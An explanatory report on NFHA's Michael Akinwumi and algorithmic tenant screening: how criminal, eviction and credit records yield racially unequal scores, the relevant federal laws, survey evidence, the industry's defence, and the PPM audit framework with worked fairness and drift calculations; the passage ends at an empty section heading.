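# Michael Akinwumi on algorithmic tenant screening and fair housing

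## Who Akinwumi is and how tenant screening works

Michael Akinwumi is Chief AI Officer of the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil rights organisation in Washington, D.C., that works against housing discrimination. He argues that the automated tools landlords use to vet rental applicants turn unequal criminal, eviction and credit records into unequal access to housing. He therefore thinks the companies that sell these tools should have to open them to audit, explain their results and face legal challenge.

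Akinwumi has made most of this case jointly with colleagues. The *2025 Fair Housing Trends Report* (Akinwumi, 2025), an annual NFHA publication with eight named authors, briefly argues that algorithmic screening is "already embedding exclusionary risk into rental markets" and calls for transparency, auditability and legal redress.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) staff biography *Michael Akinwumi, PhD* lists a doctorate in applied mathematics from the University of Alberta and earlier jobs building machine-learning systems for fintech firms, banks and insurers. Akinwumi (2025) mentioned in a social media post that his thesis modelled the dynamics of the Epstein–Barr virus. By September 2021 he was NFHA's Chief Tech Equity Officer. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, NFHA's president, Lisa Rice (2024), recalled that litigation against Facebook had persuaded the organisation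 to set up a division of researchers and engineers, headed by Akinwumi.

In 2024 he also became a civic science fellow at Rutgers University's Eagleton Institute of Politics, where he wrote guidance on AI for state legislators. The project produced a tool that, according to the institute's *Actionable AI Insights for State Leaders*, analyses state bills on housing, healthcare and finance and generates policy recommendations. Civic Science Fellows' *Bridging the AI Divide, One State at a Time* (2025), an interview about the fellowship, shows that he does not object to automated scoring as such. He said older credit-scoring technology was too weak to use alternative data, and that as a new immigrant he waited three or four years for a credit report. Newer systems, he said, could use rent and utility payments to include people without a conventional credit history, but could also reinforce existing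 bias if they lacked oversight. He called for attention to "how AI is going to be used, not just the technology itself".

### From application to decision

Screening begins when someone applies for a flat and gives the landlord identifying details, usually with an application fee that pays for the check. The landlord passes the details to a screening vendor, a company that sells tenant-screening reports, which usually combine an applicant's criminal, eviction and credit records. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development, HUD (2024), described the next steps in guidance that the Trump administration removed from the department's website early in 2025.

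The vendor's software searches many databases for the applicant, comparing the details on the form with public records and with datasets the vendor bought from court systems or data brokers. Some of those datasets are not updated after purchase, so later corrections to court records never reach the report. The software can also put one person's record into another person's file. Shelterforce, a housing magazine, reported in June 2025 that vendors rarely check their findings by hand, because doing so takes time and money, and that a report may describe a stranger with a similar name or address.

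Basic reports contain credit information and court records. The court records tend to include eviction cases landlords have filed, regardless of outcome, and criminal entries as minor as traffic tickets. According to HUD, some vendors add medical debt, student loans or even the number of phone numbers an applicant has had. Few reports include the applicant's history of paying rent, which the housing advocates who spoke to Shelterforce consider the only good indicator of whether someone will pay rent in the future.

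The vendor may use these records to compute a screening score, which is a number or a recommendation to accept or decline. The landlord might set the rules, such as requiring a credit score above 700, or the vendor might set them, or each might set some, but the vendor always controls which settings the landlord can change. In simpler systems, the software only gathers records, and a person decides, for example, that three misdemeanours are too many. More ambitious systems use machine learning. The vendor gives a model data about a group of people, some of whom were evicted, and the model identifies the variables that correlate with eviction. Those variables become the criteria for new applicants, although no person chose them individually, and the landlord and applicant may be unable to find out which of them led to a refusal.

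The landlord makes the final decision and can accept the applicant, refuse, or accept on condition of an extra fee. In practice, the score can decide the outcome. It is sometimes the only information the landlord receives, according to *Digital Denials*, a report by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). Mary Louis, a Massachusetts renter who later sued the vendor SafeRent, tried to appeal a refusal by sending references from two landlords showing that she had paid her rent early or on time for 16 years. The management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result, Fortune (2024) reported.

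Vendors present their service as an efficient way to avoid problem tenants, and some advertise that automation makes discrimination less likely. HUD accepted that landlords have a legitimate interest in tenants who will pay the rent and follow the lease. People disagree about whether the reports identify such tenants. Eric Dunn, who directs litigation at the National Housing Law Project, told Shelterforce that no studies show any real benefit. Dunn is a professional advocate for tenants, but vendors disclose so little about how their software works that outsiders have trouble testing either side's claim.

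Most renters in the United States can expect to go through some form of tenant screening. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI + Tenant Screening* (2026) reports that more than 90 percent of landlords require it, and Gold's law review article *Asymmetrical Tenancies* (2025) calls screening reports a standard feature of rental applications. Figures on automated scores are more limited. The 2025 Trends Report, which Akinwumi co-wrote, cites surveys of landlords in three states by TechEquity Collaborative, a group that studies the technology industry's effects on housing and labour. Almost two-thirds of the landlords surveyed in California had received reports with AI-generated scores or recommendations, as had roughly 60 percent in Georgia and North Carolina. "AI-generated" is a loose label, because a landlord who sees only a number may not know whether a machine-learning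 model or a fixed formula produced it.

### The two federal laws

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 bans discrimination in housing because of race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status or national origin. Lawyers distinguish two ways of breaking it. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait or a proxy, a variable that stands in for the trait because the two are correlated. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that harms a protected group disproportionately without sufficient justification. For example, if a landlord refuses anyone with a criminal record in order to limit the number of Black tenants, the policy is disparate treatment, and HUD noted that this remains so even when some Black applicants get in. If the landlord has no such purpose, but the policy excludes far more Black than white applicants and does little to predict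 who will keep to a lease, a challenge would rest on disparate impact. This theory matters a great deal for software, because a scoring model has no motive for a court to discover. HUD wrote the theory into a rule in 2013 and the Supreme Court accepted it in 2015. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) traces this history up to HUD's 2026 proposal to rescind the rule.

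The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers screening vendors much as it covers credit bureaus. It requires them to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy and to let people see and dispute what is in their files. Shelterforce explains that vendors may report evictions for only seven years, and that a landlord who refuses an applicant must give the vendor's contact details and mention the right to get a copy of the report and dispute it. A vendor has 30 days to answer a dispute, The Markup found in a 2020 investigation, and by then the landlord may have let the flat to someone else. Many applicants never get as far as a dispute, and only three percent could identify the company that had screened them, according to research that Akinwumi and co-authors cite. The Act also offers little to people whose files are correct. An applicant with an accurate low credit score has nothing to dispute,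 and anyone who objects to the score's use in choosing tenants has to rely on the Fair Housing Act or state law.

### What Akinwumi has said about screening

Akinwumi himself has said little about tenant screening reports, which landlords buy, and far more about lending and AI in housing generally. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) Responsible AI Lab, which he heads, lists papers on mortgage underwriting, state legislation and language models, but none devoted to screening alone. A 2023 privacy report that NFHA wrote with TechEquity covers screening as one of several topics. His March 2024 testimony to the US Commission on Civil Rights was about facial recognition, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA’s Chief Responsible AI Officer To Testify Before U.S. Commission* (2024). His recent work with Samad and colleagues tested seven language models in four cities for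 racial steering, which means directing home seekers towards neighbourhoods according to their race.

Akinwumi's statements relevant to tenant screening start in February 2022. In *Purpose, Process, and Monitoring*, Akinwumi, Rice and Sharma (2022) proposed a framework for auditing algorithms in housing and lending, and named tenant screening among six kinds of system that auditors should examine. The paper is joint work and represents the position of the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA). In the press release, the NFHA (2022) quoted Akinwumi himself predicting that the framework would "drastically limit the capacity of models to harm consumers" if the industry embraced it.

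On 5 May 2025 he addressed tenants directly, in an online session of the National Low Income Housing Coalition (NLIHC) on AI, tenants' rights and access to housing. According to the coalition's summary of the event, *Now Available* (2025), he challenged the idea that AI tools are inherently efficient and said that flawed data often leads them to reproduce inequities that fall hardest on Black and Latino communities. He urged tenants to demand transparency and to question how landlords reach their decisions. This advice suits someone who has just been rejected because of a screening score, and his point about efficiency contradicts the vendors' main selling point. But the summary names only tools for setting rents and granting mortgages, so applying his remarks to screening requires a small inference.

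The 2025 Trends Report followed in November. It covers screening in a single paragraph, which relies on TechEquity's surveys rather than on any NFHA test of a screening tool. In its press release for the report, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2025) went further than that paragraph and called for mandatory fairness audits of AI and federal transparency standards. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) again lists Akinwumi among its authors. Its section on AI has headings for federal agencies, estate agents, property insurance and data centres, but none for tenant screening.

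In August 2026 Akinwumi spoke to estate agents in Wisconsin about their use of AI. Larsen (2026), in *The Fair Housing Question*, quotes him telling them, in a discussion of chatbots, that "your license does not transfer to the AI vendor", meaning that the professional who uses the system stays answerable under the Fair Housing Act. HUD had taken the same view of landlords in 2024. It held them responsible for their rental decisions even when they hand most of the screening to a vendor, and said the vendor can be liable as well.

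The sharpest criticism of screening in Akinwumi's Substack newsletter comes from other people. Writing as datawumi in *Code, Community, and Environment* (2026), he reported on NFHA's national conference, where panellists warned of an "algorithmic monoculture" in which landlords hand their decisions to a handful of predictive models. The panellists, whom he does not name, said that these models use biased eviction and credit data to produce speculative scores that shut out thousands of qualified applicants. He relays their warning sympathetically.

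The worry about monoculture is that if landlords all buy the same score, an applicant refused by one is likely to be refused by the rest, whereas landlords who make their own judgments may disagree. A few large vendors could serve most landlords, even though housing advocates put the number of vendors at roughly 2,000, and small vendors may draw on the same court and credit data as their rivals. Shelterforce reported that an error a tenant has corrected with one vendor can reappear at the next building, under different software. Monoculture is therefore plausible, but the Substack post gives no market shares or count of repeated refusals, and in Akinwumi's account nobody at the conference quantified its extent.

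The post also lists remedies that housing advocates favour. Positive-only rent reporting adds a tenant's on-time payments to the credit file but leaves out missed ones. Cash-flow underwriting judges an applicant by the money moving in and out of a bank account. It would rely on Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which concerns consumers' access to their own financial data. Both are close to what Akinwumi himself had said about rent and utility payments in the 2025 interview. They would keep automated scoring but change the records it uses.

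## How criminal, eviction and credit records produce unequal scores

A screening score can differ by race even if the software never receives anyone's race. The records used to produce it differ by race, and the software or the landlord treats them as signs of a bad tenant. The law review article *A Home for Digital Equity* describes this as an old problem, since landlords have long rejected people based on imperfect proxies that, in the United States, very often track race. How serious the problem is depends on whether the records are accurate and whether they predict that a tenancy will end in unpaid rent, serious damage or eviction.

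### Criminal records

A criminal record starts with an arrest and may later include a charge, a verdict and a sentence. Courts and prison departments publish parts of this history. In *Which Information Matters*, the urban planning researcher Wonyoung So (2022) cites figures showing that only 18.9 percent of 123,594 felony arrests in New York in 2019 led to convictions. The paper also examines 25 sample screening reports from 20 vendors. Many of them combined arrest, charge, verdict and sentence as if they were one event, so a landlord could easily mistake a dropped felony charge for a conviction.

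Black and Hispanic men are disproportionately likely to have criminal records, and arrests depend on where police patrol as well as on what people do. Some records have little to do with the applicant's own conduct. Texas Housers' *Tenant Screening in Texas* (2025) points out that survivors of domestic violence can end up with a record when police arrest both people at the scene.

Akinwumi's remarks on screening data concern eviction and credit more than crime, but NFHA and six other organisations signed the ACLU's *Addressing Technology's Role in Housing Discrimination* (2021), a joint memo to federal officials. The memo argued that software used in housing, credit and the criminal legal system too often amplifies racial inequity.

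Vendors also attach criminal records to the wrong people. The Consumer Data Industry Association, the trade body for credit bureaus and screening vendors, told two federal agencies in its *Comment to Tenant Screening Request for Information* (2023) that matching is hard because court records rarely contain Social Security numbers or addresses, and some lack a middle name or full date of birth. According to Torres Rodriguez, in *Data feminism to mitigate algorithmic harm in tenant screening*, vendors rely heavily on names alone, and sometimes on just the first few letters. Asian and Latino applicants run a higher risk of a false match because more of them share the same names, a disparity separate from any inequality in policing.

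The Consumer Data Industry Association relies on federal studies of people released from prison to argue that criminal records predict trouble in a tenancy. In one study, police rearrested 83 percent of former state prisoners within nine years. In another, 32 percent of those who had served time for a violent offence were arrested for another violent offence within five years. These rates are high, and a landlord could reasonably worry about a recent conviction for serious violence. But the studies followed only former prisoners, and a screening report may list a misdemeanour or an arrest that never led to a conviction. They also measured arrests, not unpaid rent, damage or harm to neighbours. They lend some support to checking for recent violent convictions, but almost none to rejecting everyone with a record.

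### Eviction records

An eviction record begins when a landlord files a case, whatever the outcome. Brokers such as LexisNexis collect the filings from court websites. Research that So reviews found that many landlords file to collect overdue rent and late fees, not to remove the tenant. Once the tenant pays, the case ends and the tenancy continues. Almost half of filings are part of a series against the same tenant. In Washington, D.C., only 5.5 percent of the cases filed in 2018 ended in an executed eviction.

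Black renters face a disproportionate share of eviction cases. Eviction Lab's *The Scarlet E* reports that Black Americans make up 18.6 percent of renters but more than half of eviction filings. Torres Rodriguez found a smaller gap in a sample of counties, where Black adults made up 19.9 percent of renters and 32.7 percent of eviction defendants. The size of the disparity evidently depends on the places and people counted, but it is large in both sources. Texas Housers notes that young people leaving foster care also often carry eviction histories into adulthood.

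The records are also unreliable. At least 22 percent are ambiguous or false about how the case ended, according to *Comments to the FHFA on Tenant Protections for Enterprise-Backed Multifamily*, a submission by Upturn, a group that studies technology and justice. A dismissed case may appear only as a filing, which looks the same as an open case. One of the sample reports that So collected listed a dollar amount without showing whether the landlord had claimed it or a judge had ordered it. Sealing a record may not help if the vendor has an old copy. The Consumer Data Industry Association implicitly concedes the problem, but places much of the blame on the courts, by asking them to publish regular lists of sealed and expunged cases so that vendors can remove them.

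Urban Institute researchers tried to match court records to people without using unique identifiers. The institute's *Opening the “Black Box” of Tenant Screening* (2025) reports that risk profiles changed greatly depending on subjective choices about which case belonged to whom, especially when the data included eviction filings. Two vendors could therefore use the same court files to describe the same applicant differently.

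Akinwumi relayed a warning from panellists at NFHA's conference that eviction data is biased and the resulting scores are speculative. The Consumer Data Industry Association disagrees, arguing that eviction cases, unlike credit histories, are direct evidence of how someone behaved as a tenant. It says landlords file as a last resort because an eviction can cost up to $10,000. It also says that a filing alone usually indicates a missed payment, and that this is why landlords' criteria often treat a filing as harshly as a judgment.

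An eviction case dismissed because the tenant caught up on rent suggests that the rent was late. But late rent that the landlord eventually collected is a much smaller loss than an eviction, and serial filing is hard to reconcile with the idea that landlords file only as a last resort. A tenant who won in court may not have owed anything.

The association's main statistic comes from a 2016 analysis by TransUnion, a credit bureau that sells screening reports. Evicted residents had nearly three times as many earlier eviction and rent-collection records as other residents. This suggests that the records have some predictive value, but it doesn't show how many applicants with a record would later be evicted. The figure also combines evictions with debts in collection, and doesn't show whether a dismissed filing predicts anything. Upturn calls eviction records unfit for prediction because few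 tenants have lawyers and courts process the cases in bulk. That is a good reason to doubt that a record shows the tenant was at fault, though an unfair process can still produce data that correlates with later arrears.

### An invented example

In an invented example, two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and no applicant has more than one eviction filing. Courts dismissed some of the cases and ruled for the landlord in the others.

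| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With an eviction filing | 100 | 200 |
| Case dismissed | 50 | 150 |
| Judgment for the landlord | 50 | 50 |
| Accepted if any filing disqualifies | 900 | 800 |
| Accepted if only a judgment disqualifies | 950 | 950 |

The acceptance ratio, a common way to compare the groups, is one group's acceptance rate divided by the rate of the most accepted group. If any filing disqualifies an applicant, the ratio is 80 percent divided by 90 percent, or 0.89. If only a judgment does, both groups have a rate of 95 percent and the ratio is 1. The gap comes entirely from counting filings instead of judgments. Neither rule uses race, and a computer could apply either one with perfect consistency.

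The first rule rejects group B's applicants twice as often, 20 percent of the time against 10, even though the ratio of 0.89 is fairly close to 1.

The second rule closes the gap completely only because I made the number of judgments equal. If courts had instead dismissed half the cases in each group, group B would have 100 judgments to group A's 50. The ratio under the second rule would then be 900 to 950, or 0.95, so switching variables would narrow the gap without closing it. In my original example, the second rule also admits 200 people whom the first would have refused, and it is a less discriminatory alternative only if it still serves the landlord's purpose of finding tenants who will pay.

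### Credit records

Credit bureaus compile files from what lenders and debt collectors report, such as loans, card balances, missed payments and bankruptcies. A credit score is an estimate, based on that file, of how likely the person is to fall behind on a debt. Rent payments seldom appear in the files, and Akinwumi hopes newer scoring systems will include them.

Black and Latino Americans have lower credit scores on average. Past discrimination in jobs, lending and housing left many families with less savings, which makes them more likely to miss a payment after a lost job or a medical bill. The *Comment Letter To The FTC And CFPB* from NCRC, a coalition that campaigns for fair access to credit, lists credit history among the screening criteria that contribute to racial inequality in housing. Mistaken identity is less common in credit files than in court records because lenders usually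 collect Social Security numbers, but a file can still include a stranger's debt or a bill the applicant has already paid.

The Consumer Data Industry Association defends credit scores by quoting a 2010 Federal Reserve study that found "little or no evidence" that the characteristics in scoring models act as proxies for race. That finding is compatible with unequal scores. A late loan payment may predict default equally well within every racial group, and so not merely stand in for race, but a group with more late payments will still get lower scores on average. The study was also about credit, whereas landlords want to know whether a tenant will pay rent.

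Even the industry association says scores built from lease outcomes often predict a tenant's performance better than credit scores do. It also says a clean rental court record can help someone with little credit history qualify, which resembles Akinwumi's argument for using more kinds of data.

Credit history is of especially doubtful relevance for tenants with housing vouchers, because a public agency pays much of their rent. This was an issue in the lawsuit against SafeRent. The Consumer Data Industry Association replies that agencies can pay late, and that tenants can lose their eligibility and still have utilities and other costs. These risks are real, but a score that leaves out the voucher will overstate them.

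### How landlords read a score

An experiment by So tested how landlords use these records. It recruited 209 people who identified themselves as landlords on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each judged 25 simulated reports, for a total of 5,225 decisions, and could accept the applicant, accept with an extra deposit, or refuse. Five of the reports were clean, and the rest contained an eviction or criminal record of varying severity. All the credit scores were "fair", and the reports had no names.

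One group of landlords saw only that a record existed. A second saw a risk rating of low, medium or high, and had to click a link for the details. A third saw the details but no rating. So rated every eviction filing without a judgment as medium, including dismissed and settled cases, and every judgment as high. Converting So's published odds into percentages gives these acceptance rates, which include acceptance with a deposit:

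| What the landlord saw | Clean report | Filing, dismissal or settlement | Eviction judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that a record existed | 92% | 74% | 73% |
| Risk rating, details behind a link | 95% | 65% | 42% |
| Details, no rating | 95% | 74% | 68% |

The bottom row suggests that fuller reports may not protect tenants. Landlords who could read that a court had dismissed a case accepted the applicant no more often than landlords who knew only that there was a record. The difference between 74 and 68 percent was not statistically significant, so landlords appear to have treated a filing much like an eviction. In written comments, about half described a blanket policy against eviction records, while 60 percent said they weighed the details of criminal records.

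Ratings had a stronger effect. Across criminal and eviction records combined, a medium rating cut the odds of acceptance by a further 65 percent relative to clean reports, and a high rating by 86 percent. So calls this automation bias, the habit of deferring to automated output even when better information is available. But the ratings also led landlords to distinguish filings from judgments, which the details alone had mostly not done. Perhaps "medium" and "high" were easier to understand than court terminology. If so, a vendor that rated dismissed cases as low risk might help those tenants, though the experiment did not test that.

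In the experiment, So could not verify that the participants were landlords, and 87 percent of them managed fewer than ten units, so the results may not apply to large companies. The experiment also did not measure racial bias, because it hid the applicants' names. It shows how a record or rating can keep an applicant from getting a home. The racial disparity arises because the records are unequally distributed by race.

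### The surveys NFHA relies on

NFHA cites TechEquity for evidence of unequal outcomes in the market. TechEquity worked with So on a California survey, for which a market research firm paid 1,106 renters and 407 landlords to answer questions online in January and February 2024. TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024) reports that 37 percent of the landlords followed the vendor's score or recommendation, while 60 percent reviewed it individually. It also reports that 38 percent received a score or recommendation without the underlying records. When applicants failed their eviction criteria, 58 percent of landlords refused them automatically, and 49 percent did the same for debt criteria.

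TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing Update* (2025) added 600 renters and 100 landlords in each of Georgia and North Carolina, but warned that the samples were modest. The share of landlords who followed recommendations without further review was almost the same, at 38 and 35 percent. Across the three states, applicants with an eviction record were 84 percent more likely to be refused. That fits So's findings, although people with eviction records may also have lower incomes or more debt.

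In the 2025 Trends Report, Akinwumi and seven colleagues state that Black and Latino applicants were "almost half as likely" as white applicants to be accepted. This statement closely follows TechEquity's wording but has three problems.

First, NFHA credits the finding to both TechEquity reports, but it comes from California alone, and the 2025 update only repeats it. NFHA made a similar slip with the share of landlords receiving AI-generated scores. It gives "roughly 60 percent" for Georgia and North Carolina, but that is TechEquity's figure for all three states combined; the two states had 65 and 63 percent. The update also lowered California's figure from "almost two-thirds" to 57.5 percent.

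The phrase "almost half as likely" is also unclear. TechEquity gives figures of 46 percent for Black renters and 43 percent for Latino renters, but doesn't explain in the text whether they compare acceptance rates or odds (acceptances divided by refusals). If landlords accepted 80 percent of white applicants, for example, the odds would be 4 to 1. Odds 46 percent as high would be 1.84 to 1, an acceptance rate of about 65 percent, which would be a serious gap but still far more than half the white rate.

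Most importantly, the survey cannot attribute the gap to software. Hardly any of the renters could name the company that screened them, so TechEquity could not separate the applications scored by an algorithm from those judged by a person. The landlords were a separate sample, not the ones who had decided on these renters' applications. TechEquity says the gap persisted after controlling for factors such as income, but also that its research "doesn't establish a causal link" between automated screening and racial disparities. Elsewhere in the same paper, it claims that its surveys "add evidence" that AI is making disparities worse, which is more than the design can support.

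The great majority of renters in the sample had no eviction or criminal history, so those records probably explain little of the difference between the groups. Credit, unmeasured differences in finances, false matches and discrimination by landlords all remain possible causes. NFHA's figure is evidence of a racial gap in renting in California, but it shows very little about how much of that gap screening software causes.

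### The industry's case for screening

The strongest part of the industry's reply is that landlords without screening reports would still have to choose among applicants, and many would go by instinct. The Consumer Data Industry Association cites interviews that the sociologists Eva Rosen, Philip Garboden and Jennifer Cossyleon conducted with 157 landlords in four cities. Smaller landlords often judged applicants by their appearance, manner or family, and some visited applicants' homes to see whether the children were clean. The association argues that uniform criteria leave less room for such prejudice.

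Experiments give this some support. The association cites a study of rental applications in which minority applicants got fewer positive replies when landlords had less information about them. It also cites a hiring experiment conducted before and after "ban the box" laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. White applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws and 43 percent more afterwards. Employers seem to have guessed at criminal histories from race once they could no longer ask. *Racial Inequality in Rental Markets* reports preliminary results from an online survey experiment, which suggest that explicit racial bias may fall when landlords see a screening score.

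So hiding records from landlords could backfire. But consistency addresses only one source of inequality. In the invented example, the rule against filings applied equally to everyone and still refused group B twice as often. Rosen and her colleagues did not endorse algorithms as the solution either. They argued that both methods leave tenants with the burden of defying stereotypes, according to the American Sociological Association's *Study Explores the Role of Landlords in Housing Discrimination*.

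Treating all applicants the same also conflicts with assessing each one individually. In its 2016 guidance on criminal records, HUD asked landlords to consider the nature, severity and age of an offence. Landlords told the association they feared that making such exceptions would expose them to claims of unequal treatment. A written rule can partly reconcile the two, for instance by disregarding dismissed cases and old misdemeanours for everyone.

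The association also cites safety. It describes a Nebraska case in which a resident who had moved in without a background check kidnapped and raped another tenant's child. A lawsuit alleged that a check would have revealed several assault convictions. Cases like this justify some screening for violence, but they don't support counting a dismissed eviction case or a low credit score against an applicant.

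The association says that only 0.35 percent of one member company's reports ever prompt a consumer inquiry about their content. This is a poor measure of accuracy because applicants who never see their report cannot question it. The association also says that very few reports contain an eviction or criminal record, so the many reports with nothing to dispute lower the rate. The error rate among reports that do contain such records would be far more useful.

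The industry sells prediction, but its case is weakest on the evidence that its predictions work. In notes on an outside report about screening, the Consumer Data Industry Association recorded the report's conclusion that there was no "clear evidence" that vendors' criteria predict future rent payment. In the same notes, the association mentioned research planned by the Urban Institute and asked whether it should also study the question itself. In its 2023 comment, the association said that outside experts have evaluated some lease-risk scores and that developers may share the results with customers, although the methods are usually proprietary.

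## Auditing a screening tool and explaining its decisions

Purpose, Process and Monitoring (PPM), the 2022 audit framework that Akinwumi co-wrote, examines a model from the decision to build it through its use on actual applicants. Akinwumi called it "system-oriented" in the National Fair Housing Alliance's press release. He and his colleagues contrast it with traditional fair lending reviews, which often looked only at a model's inputs and statistical outputs. The framework also covers lending, insurance and advertising, so an auditor has to adapt its questions to rental records. It borrows heavily from federal regulators' 2011 guidance to banks on managing the risks of their models. Most screening vendors are not banks and may keep far less documentation.

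### Purpose

The auditor starts by asking whose interests the tool serves and how its makers measure them. Landlords want tenants who pay the rent, and vendors want landlords to keep buying reports. If the score wrongly rejects a good applicant, the landlord loses little as long as someone else is waiting, and the vendor loses nothing. Neither has much reason to measure these errors, so the auditor should check whether anyone does.

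The next question is what the model optimises. In lending, PPM asks whether a model minimises defaults or maximises interest or profit. In screening, the vendor has to define "good tenant" in terms of an event recorded in a database. If that event is an eviction filing, the model's predictions will reflect both which tenants fall behind and which landlords are quick to go to court, so it could predict filings well and still predict unpaid rent poorly.

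PPM also covers where the cut-off lies and how it affects fairness. Suppose a score puts 10 percent of group A in its low band, 50 percent in the middle and 40 percent in the high band, and the figures for group B are 20, 50 and 30. A landlord who refuses only the low band accepts 90 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B, an acceptance ratio of 0.89. A stricter landlord who uses the same software but takes only the high band accepts 40 and 30 percent, and the ratio falls to 0.75. An audit of the vendor's default setting would miss much of what happens to applicants, so the auditor needs the settings landlords actually use.

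Akinwumi and colleagues accept that some systems are too harmful to build. They give no test for identifying such systems, and an auditor who starts work after a product is on sale will find it hard to recommend scrapping it.

### Process

The second stage begins with the people who built the model. PPM calls for diverse teams with training in fair housing, privacy and civil rights law, because such teams can often spot problems early. An auditor can easily verify the training and record the team's make-up, but can infer little from the make-up about whether a particular score is fair.

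The auditor then requests two reports on the data. A data imbalance report shows how each variable is distributed across the predicted outcome and across protected groups. For a screening score, it might show how many Black and white tenants in the training data had an eviction filing, and how many in each group later fell behind on rent. A missingness report shows which fields are blank and for whom. Court files often lack the outcome of a case. If a vendor's software treated a blank as a loss for the tenant, it would penalise whichever group has more incomplete files.

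Neither report would show what happened to people who never got a lease. A vendor can learn how an applicant behaved as a tenant only if a landlord accepted them. If landlords turned away most applicants with a record, the few they accepted probably had something else in their favour, such as a high income, so they are a poor guide to the rest. PPM's general question about whether the data are representative covers this problem in principle, but the framework does not mention rejected applicants.

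Some of a screening tool's inputs are scores from other companies. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) examined 15 US enforcement actions and found that bias in one score often passes into scores that use it. In the SafeRent case, the plaintiffs objected that the screening score incorporated a credit score. An auditor with full access to SafeRent's software would still have been unable to check the credit bureau's model.

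PPM next calls for the auditor to evaluate any test the vendor used to find proxies for race or another protected trait, but it does not prescribe a particular test. A simple one measures how well a variable predicts race and how much accuracy the score loses without it. A variable that predicts race well and rent payment badly should be dropped. Eviction filings are harder to judge because they may predict both. The test can measure both relationships, but it doesn't show how much accuracy is worth giving up for a smaller racial gap.

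Later in the same stage, the auditor compares the model's performance on training and test data and reads explanations for a sample of individual scores. Akinwumi and colleagues suggest concentrating on the top and bottom tenths of predictions and including people of every racial group. For tenant screening, the top and bottom tenths seem the wrong place to concentrate. If a landlord refuses the lowest 30 percent, a small difference in score can decide the outcome for applicants near the thirtieth percentile, so the auditor should sample there too.

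Finally, the vendor must document the model's limits and any uses it is unsuitable for. For example, a score built on data from tenants who pay their whole rent themselves may be unsuitable for voucher holders.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

In the most demanding part of PPM, the auditor asks for any information showing that the chosen model is the least discriminatory one that meets the design objective. Less discriminatory alternatives often exist because several models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about individual applicants, which researchers call model multiplicity. An alternative may be as simple as the rule in the earlier invented example, which counted eviction judgments and ignored filings.

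Akinwumi has since worked on how to conduct the search. Most earlier research took one type of model and adjusted its settings, which can require a lot of computing power and expertise. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025), on which he is the corresponding author, proposed comparing different types of model first, as a less demanding starting point. The study tried five types using 2021 mortgage data.

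The gap between white and Black applicants varied widely by model, but which model had the smaller gap depended on the fairness measure. Equal opportunity compares how often a model is right about people who had the same actual outcome. By that measure, the gap was 5 points for a model that classifies people by their nearest matches in the data, and 24 points for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Positive predictive parity compares how often a given prediction turns out to be correct. By that measure, the gap was 19 points for the nearest-match model and 3 for the random forest. A vendor free to pick the measure after seeing the results could make either model look fairer, which is a good reason for PPM's requirement that developers name their fairness metrics at the Purpose stage.

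The study is weaker evidence about accuracy because the mortgage data did not show who repaid. Samad and colleagues assumed that every approved borrower repaid and that every rejected applicant would have defaulted, so a model that copied a lender's past discrimination would count as accurate. They present the results as a foundation for further work. In an earlier mortgage project, which they mention in a footnote, NFHA reported that a different technique cut racial disparities in approvals by 13 percent without reducing accuracy.

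Three of the five models also treated Black applicants better when race was an input. A screening vendor could not safely copy this, because using race in a score invites a claim of disparate treatment. Chien and colleagues note that legal scholars disagree about whether safeguards could make such models lawful. They also point out that no efficient method exists for finding equally accurate and less discriminatory models. Some techniques reduce accuracy, and others require a resource-intensive search with no guarantee of finding the best trade-off. If a vendor reports finding no better model, an auditor can judge whether the search was reasonable but usually cannot prove that none exists.

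### Monitoring

Once landlords are using the score, PPM has the auditor check whether live applicants still resemble the people in the training data. The auditor compares the patterns of missing data, the distribution of each variable and the distribution of the scores. One tool that Akinwumi and colleagues name for this is the population stability index. It divides the scores into bands and adds up the following quantity for every band:

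(p − q) × ln(p/q)

Here p is the band's share of live applicants, q is its share of the training data, and ln is the natural logarithm. With invented shares, the calculation looks like this:

| Score band | Training share (q) | Live share (p) | (p − q) × ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0405 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| High | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0405 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.081 |

PPM gives no thresholds. By a common rule of thumb in credit scoring, a value below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything higher suggests that the model may need rebuilding. A result of 0.08 would therefore count as stable, even though refusals would have risen from 20 to 30 percent of applicants for a landlord who refuses everyone in the low band. The index would also be 0.08 if refusals had fallen from 30 to 20 percent, because swapping p and q does not change it.

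The index also ignores which group the applicants in each band belong to. Suppose the training data had 500 people from each of two groups, with 100 from each in the low band. Among 1,000 live applicants, again split evenly, the low band has 50 people from group A and 150 from group B, and opposite changes in the high band keep the totals the same. The index is exactly zero, yet a landlord who refuses the low band now accepts 90 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B, instead of 80 percent of each. The index would also be zero for a score that was unfair from the beginning and never changed. PPM separately tells the auditor to compare fairness metrics before and after launch, which would catch the new gap between groups A and B if the auditor knew each applicant's group.

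The rest of the stage deals with attacks on the model. In a membership inference attack, an outsider works out from a model's behaviour whether a particular person's record was in its training data. For a screening model trained on evicted tenants, a successful attack could reveal that someone had been evicted. PPM recommends defences such as differential privacy, which adds enough noise that no single record has much influence on the result. It also recommends protecting against people who try to manipulate the scores.

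### What NFHA asks lawmakers to require

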